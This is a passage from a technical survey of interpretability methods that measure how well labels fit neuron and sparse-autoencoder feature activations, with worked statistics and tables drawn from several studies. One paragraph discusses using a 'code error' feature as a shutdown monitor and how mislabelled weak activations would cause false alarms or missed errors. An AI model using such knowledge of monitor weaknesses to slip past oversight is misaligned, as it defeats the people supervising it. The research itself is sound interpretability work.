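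The four features had straightforward interpretations, which made them easier for the judge, and Templeton and colleagues say the four are not representative of all the features they found. They also applied the rubric to randomly chosen features and to neurons in the preceding layer, and found that the features were significantly more specific than the neurons. This supports a comparison between SAE features and neurons, but it does not establish how often an ordinary feature's label fits, which would require giving every firing equal weight.

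The judge's mistakes also distort the shape of the curve. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 5% of matching texts and wrongly accepts 5% of the others. If the true share of matches is 98% among strong activations and 2% among weak ones, the judge will report about 93% and 7%. These errors flatten the decline and have a larger relative effect at the weak end, where the reported share is more than three times the true one. Templeton and colleagues checked some examples by hand and found the ratings generally sound. Having people label a sample of weak activations would show how many of the judge's matches at that end are correct.

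*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares the highest activations of two features with a lower band. The first feature's highest activations concern nuclear weapons, such as a passage on building atomic bombs. Between 1.58 and 2.02, it fires on international conflict more generally, such as a passage on sending troops to Afghanistan and Iraq. The second feature's highest activations concern the Space Shuttle. Between 1.94 and 2.82, only some activations concern spacecraft. One falls on "enterprise" in a reference to the USS Enterprise, an aircraft carrier that shares its name with a shuttle.

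A broader label would cover the first feature's lower band, but no sensible broader label would cover both a spacecraft and a ship that happens to share its name. The paper describes this loss of focus as common, but it gives examples of how labels fail and does not measure how often they do.

### Labelled photographs at rising cut-offs

With images, researchers can start from the label and collect inputs that clearly do or do not show the concept. Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler did this for the 64 neurons in the last hidden layer of a network that sorts photographs into ten kinds of scene, such as bathrooms, highways and skyscrapers. The labels came from the same group's earlier work, *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods for Hidden Neuron Activation Analysis* (Dalal, Rayan and colleagues, 2024). The group ran 1,370 photographs, whose objects were known, through the network and, for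 each neuron, separated those that activated it from those that did not. A reasoning program then searched about two million categories derived from Wikipedia for those that best separated the two groups. It ranked categories by the share of photographs they sorted correctly, meaning that they covered the activating photographs and excluded the others.

*Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* tests these labels on new photographs found by searching Google Images for each label. It reports how many photographs without the concept activate the neuron above 0, 20, 40 and 60% of its maximum recorded activation. The second column below gives the share of photographs with the concept that activate the neuron at all. The last row counts a photograph only if it activates all three neurons.

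| Label and neuron | With the concept, above 0 | Without it, above 0 | Without it, above 20% | Without it, above 40% | Without it, above 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffet (62) | 83.6% | 32.7% | 12.4% | 3.7% | 0.8% |
| Building (0) | 89.0% | 72.3% | 39.6% | 12.0% | 2.3% |
| Central reservation of a road (43) | 95.5% | 85.0% | 58.0% | 19.7% | 2.9% |
| Skyscraper (22, 54 and 63 together) | 95.4% | 29.1% | 3.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

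At a cut-off of zero, the neuron for central reservations hardly discriminates, firing on 95.5% of the photographs that show one and 85% of those that don't. Raising the cut-off removes most of the false alarms. Requiring several neurons to fire together also reduces them. For "skyscraper", neuron 22 alone fires on 54.9% of the photographs without one, while the group of three neurons fires on 29.1% of them and still fires on 95.4% of the photographs with one.

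The paper calls these percentages error margins. It takes the 12.4% for buffets to mean that when neuron 62 passes 20% of its maximum, the conclusion that the photograph shows a buffet will be wrong in at most about 12.4% of cases. That does not follow. The 12.4% is a share of the photographs without a buffet, and the error rate of a detection is a share of the photographs that activate the neuron. One is the complement of statistical specificity and the other is the complement of specificity as defined here. Converting between them requires the prevalence π of the concept:

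specificity = πh / (πh + (1 − π)f)

where h is the share of photographs with the concept that pass the cut-off, and f is the share of those without it that pass.

For buffets, h at the 20% cut-off can be no higher than 83.6%, the share of buffet photographs that activate the neuron at all. If half of all photographs showed a buffet, up to 87% of detections would be right, which is close to the paper's interpretation. The limit would fall to 43% if one photograph in ten showed a buffet, and to 6% if one in a hundred did. Even at the 60% cut-off, where f is only 0.8%, at most about half the detections would be right if one photograph in a hundred showed a buffet. The same network and label could therefore seem reliable on restaurant photographs and nearly useless on holiday photographs.

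The researchers also checked the percentages on 1,050 randomly chosen photographs from ADE20K, a collection with labelled objects, after paying online workers to add missing labels. They expected the false-alarm rates to be no higher there than on the Google images, and this was true for some labels. For example, the neuron for central reservations fired above zero on 44.9% of the ADE20K photographs without one, compared with 85.0% on Google. But the rates for buffets were higher on ADE20K at every cut-off (25.8% against 12.4% at the 20% level), and the rate for pedestrian crossings at the 40% cut-off was 9.8%, compared with 1.5% on Google.

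The new rates were significantly lower for 13 of the 33 labels at the zero cut-off and for 23 at the 60% cut-off. A second test also supported the researchers' hypothesis, but they ran it only on the labels that had passed the first. Labels selected for having lower rates will tend to pass again, so the second test adds little evidence. The false-alarm rate at a given cut-off seems to depend heavily on which photographs a researcher collects as examples without the concept.

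Raising the cut-off also assumes that the labelled concept lies at the top of the activation range. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* finds that, in several language models, a neuron's activations for different concepts often form separate bell-shaped distributions with little overlap. If so, specificity for a concept could be highest in a middle band, and raising the cut-off would discard that band and keep activations for something else. For example, the "Ghana" neuron in CLIP responds to ethnicity at medium activations and to flags at strong ones. Even when activations for the concepts that researchers selected and labelled overlap little, specificity within a band could be low, because in an ordinary corpus the band could also contain many firings on text that belongs to none of those concepts.

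### How a broad label raises measured specificity

As with "dog" and "pet" in the earlier example, a broader label can raise specificity, whichever judge assesses it. If every instance of concept C is also an instance of a broader concept B, then at every activation level a

P(B present | activation a) ≥ P(C present | activation a)

Broadening a label usually adds the most matches among weak firings. Strong firings may already fit the narrow label almost perfectly, while weak firings often involve related things that the broad label also covers. Broadening can therefore hide the decline in fit from strong to weak firings that judging each activation level separately was meant to reveal.

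Suppose a unit fires on 0.004% of tokens, and 80% of its firings are weak, 15% moderate and 5% strong. Three candidate labels might perform as follows.

| | "the Eiffel Tower" | "Paris" | "places and travel" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tokens that fit | 0.001% | 0.05% | 5% |
| Weak firings that fit | 5% | 25% | 85% |
| Middling firings that fit | 50% | 80% | 97% |
| Strong firings that fit | 98% | 100% | 100% |
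| Specificity over all firings | 16% | 37% | 88% |
| Sensitivity | 66% | 3% | 0.07% |
| Specificity divided by prevalence | 16,400 | 740 | 18 |

"Places and travel" is the best label by specificity alone, and its plot would be almost flat. But it poorly predicts when the unit will fire, because the unit is inactive on nearly all text about places and travel. In the extreme case, the label "text" would have 100% specificity for any unit in a language model but give no information about when the unit fires.

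Dividing specificity by prevalence shows how much more common the concept is among the unit's firings than in the corpus. For Arabic script the figure is 81% over 0.13%, or about 620. The ratio also has a second reading, because

specificity / prevalence = sensitivity / density

Both sides equal the rate at which the concept and firing coincide, divided by the rate expected by chance. The unit's density does not depend on its label, so a broader label that lowers sensitivity lowers this ratio by the same factor. But the ratio cannot replace specificity, because it favours labels that are too narrow. A label that described only one passage on which the unit fired would have a ratio of 25,000, the highest possible for this unit, even though it explained almost none of the firings.

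A lenient judge can have the same effect as a broad label. On the rubric that Templeton and colleagues used, a 2 means that the description is only loosely related to the activating text. Anyone who turns the scores into a single specificity figure has to decide whether a 2 counts as a hit. If it does, the figure for a "Golden Gate Bridge" label measures how often the text is at least loosely related to the bridge, not how often the bridge is present. An activation on a different San Francisco landmark could be a hit or a false alarm depending only on the cut-off.

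One way to limit this is to grade the label's breadth separately. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), which proposes a method for labelling SAE features, gives a judging model a label and a set of activating examples. The judge marks each example 1 or 0 according to whether the label accurately covers the activating text in context. It also rates the label from 1 to 5 on whether it gives a single clear and specific account. A precise and nearly complete label earns a 5, a slightly overbroad one a 4 and a moderately broad one a 3. The instructions call for a low rating when a label lists several unrelated meanings, even if every example matches one of them. Otherwise, a labeller could reach 100% specificity on any polysemantic unit by adding each new thing the unit fires on.

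## Why weak activations depart from the label, and whether that matters

A label can fit a unit's strong activations well and its weak ones badly for several reasons, which call for different remedies. If the judge made mistakes, the unit may be fine. If the SAE learned a slightly wrong direction, better training could help. If the network uses the unit for several concepts, the mixture reflects how the network works. How much the poor fit matters depends on how much of the unit's effect comes from its weak activations.

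### The rival explanations

Bricken and colleagues' program classified only a quarter of their Arabic script feature's weakest activations as Arabic, and they offered three hypotheses for why. First, the program may be wrong, since it has trouble with spaces, newlines and split characters. Second, the network may be wrong but calibrated. If the feature's activation tracks the network's confidence that the text is Arabic, weak activations should sometimes occur on text that isn't Arabic. Third, the SAE may be too small. If the network uses more concepts than the SAE has features, the leftover concepts may appear as low activations spread over many features.

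Templeton and colleagues saw the same decline in Claude 3 Sonnet and suggested further causes. A feature may fire strongly on central examples of a concept and weakly on related ideas. The label may be slightly wrong in a way that shows mainly at low activations. Overlapping directions may also interfere with each other, making it hard for the model to activate a feature on exactly the right inputs.

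These explanations predict different things about the weak firings that do not fit the label.

| Explanation | Expected character of the misfits | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The judge is wrong | Real instances of the concept that the judge did not recognise | Have people read a sample without seeing the activations |
| The label is too narrow | Close relatives of the concept | Reword the label and judge it on fresh firings |
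| The network is unsure | Ambiguous inputs | Check whether the network's predictions hedge on the same tokens |
| The learned direction is slightly off, or the SAE is too small | Material that belongs to some other concept | Train a second SAE, or a wider one, on the same network |
| Directions interfere | A miscellany | Check whether the concepts active on those tokens have directions that overlap with the unit's |
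| The unit serves several concepts | A few coherent groups, possibly at every strength | Sort the firings into groups and plot each group's activations |

Several causes can affect the same unit, and some produce similar activations. For example, a mix of unrelated weak examples could come from interference or from an SAE that is too small. Reading weak examples is therefore a good way to catch a bad judge or a narrow label, but telling the other causes apart usually takes an experiment.

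### Judging errors, uncertainty and related ideas

Errors in the program probably explain only some of the misfits among the Arabic feature's weak activations. The program rejected 75% of the faintest activations and 2% of those above 5. Errors alone could produce that difference only if they occurred mostly on text that activates the feature weakly. This could happen to some extent, because a newline in an Arabic passage is weaker evidence of Arabic than a letter is. But according to the same program, the matching feature in a second network was more specific at activations between 0 and 1, so some of the first feature's misfits probably come from the feature or its network.

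The uncertainty explanation is plausible for this network, which has only one layer. The tokenizer splits the Arabic letter ث into two tokens, and the feature typically fires on the second. That token also completes the Cyrillic letter Ы, so the network has to combine it with the previous token to distinguish the two scripts.

A calibrated detector could also produce the 25% figure. Arabic makes up 0.13% of tokens. Raising the probability of Arabic from 0.13% to 25% multiplies the odds by about 256, and raising it to 98% multiplies them by about 38,000, so on a logarithmic scale 25% is just over halfway from 0.13% to 98%. An SAE feature subtracts a fixed amount from its input before it fires, so one that tracked the log odds could stay silent until the evidence for Arabic was considerable. Its weakest activations would then be on text with a substantial but far from certain chance of being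 Arabic. The numbers are therefore compatible with calibration, but we would need the network's predictions on those tokens to tell whether it is in fact uncertain there.

*limitations on the interpretability of learned features*, a reply to Bricken and colleagues, argues that some features could be hard to interpret even if an SAE recovered exactly the features that the network uses. In Bricken and colleagues' one-layer network, a feature's contribution to the logits, the scores that the network converts into token probabilities, has to be roughly proportional to its activation. A half-strength activation therefore marks a context where half the usual contribution is useful, and that context isn't necessarily a weaker example of any concept a person would name.

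Weak activations on related concepts are easiest to see in features that respond to a few tokens. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) counts which tokens activate an apostrophe feature at each level. The weaker activations fall on similar tokens, such as other punctuation, so a slightly broader label would cover them. The paper compares this feature with the dimension that best represents apostrophes in the residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads from and adds to. That dimension carries different information at different activation ranges, so no single label would cover it.

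### Slightly wrong directions and interference

Bricken and colleagues suggested that a learned feature might lie at a slight angle to the one they would really have liked to learn. Suppose the concept's true direction is t and the SAE has learned d, at an angle θ to t. An input contains the concept at strength s and other material at strength u along the perpendicular direction towards which d leans. The reading along d is then

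reading = s cos θ + u sin θ

At an angle of 15 degrees, an input that contains only the concept, at strength 10, gives a reading of 9.7. An input that contains only unrelated material, also at strength 10, gives a reading of 2.6. If nothing in the corpus exceeds strength 10, every reading above 2.6 comes from an input that contains the concept, but lower readings may come from inputs without it. A small angle therefore lets unrelated material produce low readings but not high ones, which is the usual pattern on a conditional plot.

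An SAE with too few features can also produce weak activations that don't fit the label, because it has to use the features it has to reconstruct concepts that have no feature of their own. The SAE with the Arabic feature had 4,096 features, and replacing the layer's activations with its reconstruction kept 79% of the layer's contribution to the network's predictions. The largest SAE in the same study, with 131,072 features, kept 94.5%. The smaller SAE was therefore missing something the network used, but we can't tell from these figures how much of it appeared as weak activations of other features.

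Interference could occur even if the SAE had learned every direction perfectly, because superposition makes the network's own directions overlap. In a space of 512 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.044 in absolute value. If 30 other concepts are present at strength 5, their combined contribution to a plain reading along the unit's direction has a standard deviation of about 1.2. The reading would then usually fall between −2.4 and 2.4 when the unit's concept is absent, and between 7.6 and 12.4 when it is present at strength 10. The same amount of noise therefore makes only the weak readings unreliable.

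Interference should differ between networks that started from different random weights, whereas real concepts should recur. Bricken and colleagues compared how strongly matching Arabic features from two such networks promote each token. Arabic tokens had high weights for both features. The other tokens formed a large central group whose weights were relatively uncorrelated, and the researchers suspected that those weights would ideally be zero.

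The activations of the two features also correlate strongly, but large values dominate a correlation, so it is little evidence of whether the weak activations agree. The two features came from different networks. To separate errors in the SAE from properties of the network, researchers would have to train two SAEs on the same network and compare, token by token, the weak activations that don't fit the label.

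### Units that serve several concepts

In the network with the Arabic feature, the neuron whose activations track that feature most closely is A/neurons/489. It responds to a mixture of non-English languages. Arabic makes up only a small part of its activation plot, and the tokens it promotes most include Russian and Korean ones. It is also the neuron most correlated with the Hebrew feature, though that correlation is only 0.1. Bricken and colleagues searched for neurons with Arabic among their 20 strongest examples and found one, with 18 examples in English, one in Cyrillic and one in Arabic. Anyone who labelled this network's neurons from their top examples would have concluded that none of them responded to Arabic.

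The researchers note that languages suit this kind of sharing because a Korean text, for example, is hardly ever also Arabic, so the neuron seldom has to represent both at once.

The training objective can favour sharing too. In the toy case with one on-off neuron and four contexts, firing on two contexts costs a loss of 0.7, against 0.8 for firing on one. Each context determines the next token, so the loss that remains is the initial uncertainty minus the information carried by the neuron's state:

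loss = ln 4 − H(q), where H(q) = −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q)

Here q is the share of inputs on which the neuron fires. H(q) is 0.56 when the neuron fires on a quarter of inputs and peaks at 0.69 when it fires on half. The advantage of a mixture therefore comes from firing more often. If one context made up half of all inputs, a neuron that fired only on that context would do just as well as any mixture. But most concepts are rare. A neuron that fired only on Arabic, which makes up 0.13% of tokens, would have an H(q) of about 0.01.

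The toy neuron does not have distinct weak and strong activations, so the example explains why a neuron might serve several concepts but not why some of them would appear only when it activates weakly. The argument also depends on the loss function. The example uses cross-entropy, as language models do in training, but SAEs are trained on squared reconstruction error, which can be equal for mixed and unmixed representations or lower for the unmixed ones. This is one reason to expect fewer mixtures among SAE features than among neurons.

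Some neurons seem to specialise in a single language. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) scores neurons in a much deeper network by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen case of the concept ranks above a randomly chosen case without it. Several neurons with Arabic labels score 1.000, the maximum, including one in layer 20 and two in layers 30 and 31. The comparison covers only the cases in one language task, and AUROC measures only ranking, so these neurons could still fire weakly on much other text. Even so, the lack of Arabic neurons in the one-layer network may reflect its small size (512 neurons) more than a general rule.

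Whether a unit serves several concepts also depends on which concepts people have names for. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept as a set of inputs. By that definition, every unit has its own concept, the set of inputs that activate it, and is polysemantic only relative to the human vocabulary. For example, A/neurons/489 serves several concepts if the available labels are "Russian", "Korean" and "Arabic", but the single label "non-English text" might cover most of its firings.

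Zhang and colleagues also work out when a single unit can match a named concept exactly. A unit in a ReLU SAE fires on one side of a flat boundary in activation space, so it can separate a concept from everything else only if the smallest convex region containing the concept's inputs does not touch the smallest one containing all other inputs. Suppose inputs lie along a line from cold to lukewarm to hot. A single cut can isolate "hot" or "cold" but not "lukewarm", because any unit that fires on every lukewarm input will also fire on all the hot ones or all the cold ones, however long it is trained.

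Requiring several units to fire together can isolate "lukewarm", since one can exclude cold inputs and another hot ones. Wider SAEs offer more boundaries to combine, but some concepts still can't be separated, especially a narrow concept nested inside a broader one. The theorems show what a suitable set of units could represent, but not whether training would find it.

### How far concepts overlap inside a unit

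The extent of sharing varies between units, so a fair estimate has to cover a whole layer. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) compared Google's open model Gemma-2-2B with JumpReLU SAEs of about 16,000 and 65,000 features trained on it. They did the same for a DeepSeek-R1 model and its SAE. Their "neurons" are single positions in a layer's output vector. Their five datasets classify words by part of speech or type of name, and texts by news topic, emotion or encyclopedia category.

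Each concept in a dataset has a list of the 80 units with the highest average activation for that concept. The overlap is the number of units on every list divided by the number on at least one. For four parts of speech, the overlap was about 38% among the neurons and 18% among the features of the smaller SAE. An overlap of 18% means that between about 18 and 37 of the 80 features were on all four lists. The larger SAE had less overlap than the smaller one on every dataset.

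Appearing on several lists is weak evidence of polysemanticity. A feature that tracks sports reports will fire on the nouns and verbs in those reports, so it could be on every part-of-speech list and still respond to one concept. The overlap count also ignores activation strength, so a unit that fires weakly on nouns and strongly on verbs counts the same as one that fires equally on both.

The team therefore also compared each unit's full activation distributions. They estimated one distribution per concept and calculated the Jensen–Shannon distance between them, scaled so that 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. The layer's score is the average over its units.

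| Dataset | Concepts | Neurons | SAE, 16,000 features | SAE, 65,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 4 | 0.343 | 0.539 | 0.600 |
| News topics | 4 | 0.366 | 0.650 | 0.709 |
| Emotions | 6 | 0.322 | 0.431 | 0.446 |
| Encyclopedia categories | 14 | 0.405 | 0.621 | 0.680 |
| Types of name | 7 | 0.308 | 0.581 | 0.621 |

The squared distance is the share of uncertainty about the concept that is removed by knowing the unit's activation, if all concepts are equally common. For parts of speech, a neuron with the average score removes 12% of the uncertainty. A feature with the average score removes 29% in the smaller SAE and 36% in the larger one. SAE features separate the concepts clearly better than neurons do, but for most concepts, a typical activation is compatible with several concepts.

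Part of the SAEs' advantage may come from a scoring rule. Fereidouni and colleagues gave a distance of 1 to any unit whose activations all came from a single concept. A rare feature that fired on three examples, all sports reports, would get a perfect score. Wide SAEs tend to have many rare features, so the rule probably favours them.

These are JumpReLU SAEs, which zero out activations below a learned threshold, so the remaining overlap cannot come from the weak activations that a plain ReLU SAE would have kept. The study does not include a ReLU SAE of the same width, so it does not show how much the threshold helped.

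### Weighting firings by strength

Specificity counts every firing equally, although an activation of 6 may affect the network far more than one of 0.5. An expected value plot accounts for this by multiplying the height of each bar in the activation histogram by the activation level at that bar. The area of a bar then shows how much of the unit's total activation comes from that level. Cammarata and colleagues used this method for curve detectors, and Bricken and colleagues used it for the Arabic feature.

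Suppose a unit fires weakly 1,000 times, with an activation of 0.5, and strongly 100 times, with an activation of 6. The concept is present in 25% of the weak firings and 98% of the strong ones.

| | Firings | On concept | Total activation | Activation on concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (0.5) | 1,000 | 250 | 500 | 125 |
| Strong (6) | 100 | 98 | 600 | 588 |
| All | 1,100 | 348 | 1,100 | 713 |
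| Share on concept | | 32% | | 65% |

By count, about two thirds of the firings are off the concept. By weight, about two thirds of the activation is on it. In general,

weighted specificity = specificity × (mean activation on concept / mean activation overall)

so weighting helps a label only if the concept produces stronger firings than everything else. Bricken and colleagues found that most of the Arabic feature's activation came from Arabic script, which was to be expected, since most of its firings, and nearly all the strong ones, were on Arabic.

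Even with weighting, the share can be low for some units. If the invented unit had 10,000 weak firings instead of 1,000, they would supply nearly 90% of its total activation, and the weighted share would fall to 33%.

### Why strong activations should matter more

The weighted plot is a fair summary if a firing's effect on the network is proportional to its activation. In a one-layer model, the effect is almost exactly proportional. Each feature adds its direction, multiplied by its activation, to the layer's output, and a rescaling step and a fixed matrix then convert that output to logits. If the Arabic feature raises the logit of an Arabic token by 0.5 for each unit of activation, a firing at 6 adds 3 to the logit and multiplies the token's odds by about 20. A firing at 0.5 adds 0.25 and multiplies the odds by about 1.3.

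Bricken and colleagues tested the effect of an Arabic feature by ablation, setting it to zero and rerunning the rest of the network. This made Arabic tokens less likely both where the feature was strong and where it was about half as strong, with larger changes where it was stronger. Mid-range activations therefore had the same kind of effect as the strongest ones.

They admit the argument is weaker for deeper models, where later layers are nonlinear and can amplify or ignore their inputs. The case for proportionality there rests on heuristic arguments, such as the many linear paths through a network, and on continuity, since the effect of an activation must shrink to zero as the activation does. Continuity alone cannot show that an activation of 6 matters more than one of 0.5. A later neuron could switch on once a feature reached 0.4 and respond almost identically to any higher value.

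Templeton and colleagues drew the same conclusion for Claude 3 Sonnet. They expected very weak activations not to mean much, and were reassured by the high specificity of the strong ones. When they fixed the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its maximum activation, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Experiments like this support the label for strong activations, but are poor evidence about activations at a hundredth of the maximum.

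### How much of the effect lies at the top

Weak activations may have more total effect than strong ones because they are much more common, even if each one matters less. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured this in ResNet-50, an image classifier. They set one channel at a time to zero and recorded how the accuracy and the loss changed on each image of the ImageNet validation set. They defined the impact on an image as the average of the two changes, each taken as a fraction of the network's total. They then ranked the images by how strongly each one activated the channel and added up the absolute impact, starting with the strongest activation.

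The last column of the table below gives the result for an invented unit whose activations follow an exponential distribution and whose impact is exactly proportional to its activation.

| Strongest images included | First layer | Last stage | Average over all channels | Invented proportional unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03% (15 images) | 0.05% | 0.32% | 0.26% | 0.27% |
| 0.2% (100 images) | 0.32% | 2.0% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
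| 2% | 2.7% | 13.6% | 10.2% | 9.8% |
| 10% | 12.4% | 39.4% | 31.4% | 33% |
| 50% | 55.2% | 84.6% | 77.5% | 85% |

Some earlier methods labelled a channel from the 15 images that activated it most strongly, which account for about 0.25% of its impact. Oikarinen and Weng conclude that a faithful explanation has to cover the whole activation range.

The same figures show that strong activations do matter more per image. The top 0.2% of images have 7.6 times the impact of an average image, and about 10 times in the last stage. The proportional unit gives results close to the measured average, so the study is compatible with the argument that effect grows with activation. The two claims conflict only if "matters most" is taken to mean the total effect of all firings instead of the effect of each one. The proportional unit's match with the average could be a coincidence, though, because the average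 combines layers that behave very differently. In the first layer, impact is spread almost evenly across images.

Two features of the design probably inflate the impact attributed to weak activations. First, it adds up absolute impacts. If weak activations shift the prediction randomly, sometimes for better and sometimes for worse, the shifts nearly cancel in practice but still add to the total. Second, setting a channel to zero also removes its ordinary background level, which later layers may rely on for every image.

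The figures do not carry over directly to SAE features either. A feature that is inactive on 99.9% of tokens has no impact on them, so all its impact comes from the top 0.1%. The comparable figure for a feature would be the share of its impact that comes from its strongest activations.

The study also found channels that respond to different things at lower activations than at higher ones. Neuron 136 in the last stage responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. These lower activations are hard to dismiss as noise because a person can name what they respond to. Neuron 140 responds to birds throughout, with different kinds of bird at different levels. A label based on the images that activate each neuron most strongly would miss neuron 136's response to dog-like animals and would be slightly too narrow for neuron 140.

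### Removing the weak activations

If weak activations were mostly noise, researchers could remove them. Templeton and colleagues report that setting activations below a threshold to zero can improve specificity among weak activations without substantially increasing the SAE's reconstruction error.

Reconstruction error is not very sensitive to the loss of weak activations, because it grows with the square of what is missing. Deleting a firing at 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the squared error, and deleting one at 6 adds about 36, assuming that the feature's direction has length 1 and overlaps little with the others. If a unit's activations are exponentially distributed with a mean of 1, deleting every activation below the mean removes about 63% of its firings, 26% of its total activation and 8% of its summed squared activation.

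| Measure | Share removed by a cut-off at the mean |
|---|---|
| Firings | 63% |
| Total activation | 26% |
| Total squared activation | 8% |

A change that looks minor in the reconstruction could therefore remove a quarter of what the feature contributes to the next layer. A more direct test would be to delete only the weak activations, run the rest of the network and measure how much worse its predictions get.

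The cut-off also removes real instances of the concept. In the earlier example with 1,000 weak and 100 strong firings, dropping the weak ones would raise specificity from 32% to 98%, but it would also remove 250 of the 348 correct firings.

Fereidouni and colleagues tried a finer approach than a cut-off to remove one concept from a model's behaviour and leave the others intact. They compared setting the relevant units to zero with damping only the activations typical of the target concept. Their own damping method uses the distributions for each concept to estimate the probability that an activation came from the target, then reduces the activation by that proportion. It shrinks an activation with a 90% chance of coming from the target to a tenth of its value, and leaves activations far outside the target's usual range unchanged.

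The researchers scored each method by the drop in accuracy on the target concept minus the drop on other concepts. Partial methods beat full masking in most cases. The researchers' damping method worked better on SAE features than on neurons in 38 of 40 comparisons, compared with 19 of 40 for full masking.

Setting off-target activations to zero did extra damage, which is evidence that they contribute to the network's computation. The experiment divides activations by concept, not by strength, so it doesn't show how much the weakest ones contribute.

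### When weak misfits matter

An off-label firing pushes the network in the same direction as a correct one, though less strongly if the firing is weaker. When the Arabic feature fires faintly on a Cyrillic passage, it slightly raises the chance of Arabic tokens unless the rest of the network counteracts it. This suggests checking a label against the unit's effects as well as the inputs that activate it. Liu and Deng (2026), in *Beyond Activation Patterns*, object that labels inferred from activations overlook the computational role that SAE features exist to serve. Their method uses the network's weights and needs no activation data. In their experiments on Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1 models, about a quarter of the features directly predicted output tokens. For those features, the weights provide evidence about the label that does not depend on any activation interval.

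Researchers steer a model by fixing a feature at a high value to change what the model does. Steering depends mainly on the feature's direction, so it matters little if the label is wrong for weak activations. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* contrasts this with monitoring, where such errors matter more, and gives the example of a system that shuts a model down when its "code error" feature fires too much.

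Templeton and colleagues found that the feature fired on a misspelled variable in Python, C and Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in English prose. It also fired on division by zero and on invalid input to a function, so they concluded that it represents a broad variety of errors in code. These tests showed that code errors activate the feature, but did not count the other inputs that do. According to the notes, it also fires on many things that are not code errors, so the monitor would raise too many false alarms, or miss some real errors if its threshold were higher.

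## Measuring whether a unit fires whenever its concept is present

A monitor built on the "code error" feature misses any error on which the feature doesn't fire, so its value depends on the feature's sensitivity. Sensitivity is harder to measure than specificity because the researcher has to find instances of the concept without relying on the unit's activations. A search based on activations would leave out every instance where the unit doesn't fire. Reading text at random is slow when the concept is rare. If one token in 1,000 is an instance, a reader has to go through about 100,000 tokens to find 100.

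Researchers have used language models to find the concept in existing text, write new text that contains it, or reword and translate sentences. These methods produce different sets of instances, and a unit can fire reliably on one set but not on another.

### Searching a corpus with a language model

Bricken and colleagues could find Arabic script or DNA with a program, but no simple program can identify text about neuroscience. Nicholas Turner, Adam Jermyn and Joshua Batson of Anthropic used Claude to find text containing such concepts, a method they call dataset filtering. Claude only has to recognise the concept in ordinary text. If it wrote the examples, it would have to reproduce all the ways the concept comes up, in the right proportions.

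Their prompt gives Claude a text sample and a "potentially fuzzy concept". Claude reasons about how often the text mentions the concept and how central it is to the meaning, then scores the concept's relevance from 0 to 10. The team first tried the prompt on text that activates the brain sciences feature. Scores from different versions of Claude rarely differed by more than two points, though Claude 3 Haiku tended to give all-or-nothing scores. The team also found its manual checks reassuring.

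Claude 3.5 Sonnet then rated 160,000 snippets of 128 tokens, about 20 million tokens, for each of the four concepts that Templeton and colleagues plotted. The team ran the network on each snippet inside a longer passage of 2,048 tokens, so the features had plenty of context. They counted a feature as firing if it was active on any token in the snippet. A feature's sensitivity is the share of highly rated snippets on which it fires.

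The search found too few snippets about the Golden Gate Bridge to test that feature. If one snippet in 100,000 were about the bridge, 160,000 snippets would contain one or two, and finding 100 would require rating about ten million. A keyword search would require rating fewer snippets, but it would miss passages that describe the bridge without naming it.

The other three features failed to fire on most of the relevant snippets. For example, the brain sciences feature did not fire on any token of a passage about how scar tissue stops nerve fibres from regrowing, which Claude rated 10 for neuroscience. The tourist attractions feature did not fire on a description of Angkor Wat, which Claude rated 9.

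The team also counted how many snippets rated 9 or 10 activated each of the other features in the dictionary. The three highlighted features ranked in the top 0.1% to 10%, well behind the top feature for each concept. The feature that fired on the most neuroscience snippets seems to respond to descriptions of experimental methods in human studies, whether or not they concern the brain. The top feature for transit infrastructure was hard to interpret. The best result was for tourist attractions, where a feature that responds to the history of such places fired on every snippet rated 9 or above but missed some when the team lowered the cut-off.

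Counting a feature as active if it fires anywhere in the snippet favours features that fire often. A feature that fired on a random 1% of tokens would be active in 72% of 128-token snippets, whatever their subject, and one that fired on a random 0.1% would be active in 12%. A high rank on this test is therefore weak evidence that a feature tracks the concept unless its specificity is also high. The low scores of the highlighted features are more striking under this rule, since they had 128 chances to fire on each snippet.

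Errors by the judge can instead make sensitivity look too low. Suppose 160 of the 160,000 snippets are really about the concept, and the judge also gives a high rating to 0.1% of the rest, or about 160 more. A feature that fires on 80% of the real instances and none of the false ones would appear to have 40% sensitivity. The strict cut-off of 9 and the manual checks reduce this risk, and the passages on nerve fibres and Angkor Wat are plainly about their concepts. But the bulletin presents its findings as preliminary, like results shared at a lab meeting. They are good evidence that the three features miss many clear instances, though they are poor evidence of how often SAE features in general do so.

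### When the label and the unit fail together

The brain sciences result has two possible explanations. The feature may miss neuroscience text that it should fire on, or it may fire consistently on something narrower, such as research on the mind, in which case the label is too broad. Dataset filtering cannot distinguish the two because it selects text that matches the label.

Tests that ask a language model to write new text from the label have the same problem. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen et al., 2025) mentions earlier work that generated such examples and measured how strongly they activated the unit. Suppose a feature fires on every mention of watermelons and on nothing else. Given the label "fruit", a model might write ten texts of which one mentions watermelon, so the feature would score 10%, whereas the label "watermelon"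 would give it 100%. An overly narrow label has the opposite effect. If a feature fires on watermelons and on half of all mentions of melons, the label "watermelon" gives it a perfect score, and the test doesn't show that it misses the other melons.

Text written from a label can also mention the concept without containing it. If the label is "curly braces", a model might write sentences about curly braces that have no braces in them.

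Testing the label and the unit together is reasonable for a neuron, but an SAE feature may itself be faulty. To find such faults, Tian and colleagues tested the features without using labels.

### Writing new texts from a feature's own examples

They first record where each feature fires on about 2 million tokens of text. For each feature, they collect the ten examples with the highest activations and five more drawn with probability proportional to activation. Each example consists of the token that activated the feature and the ten tokens on each side.

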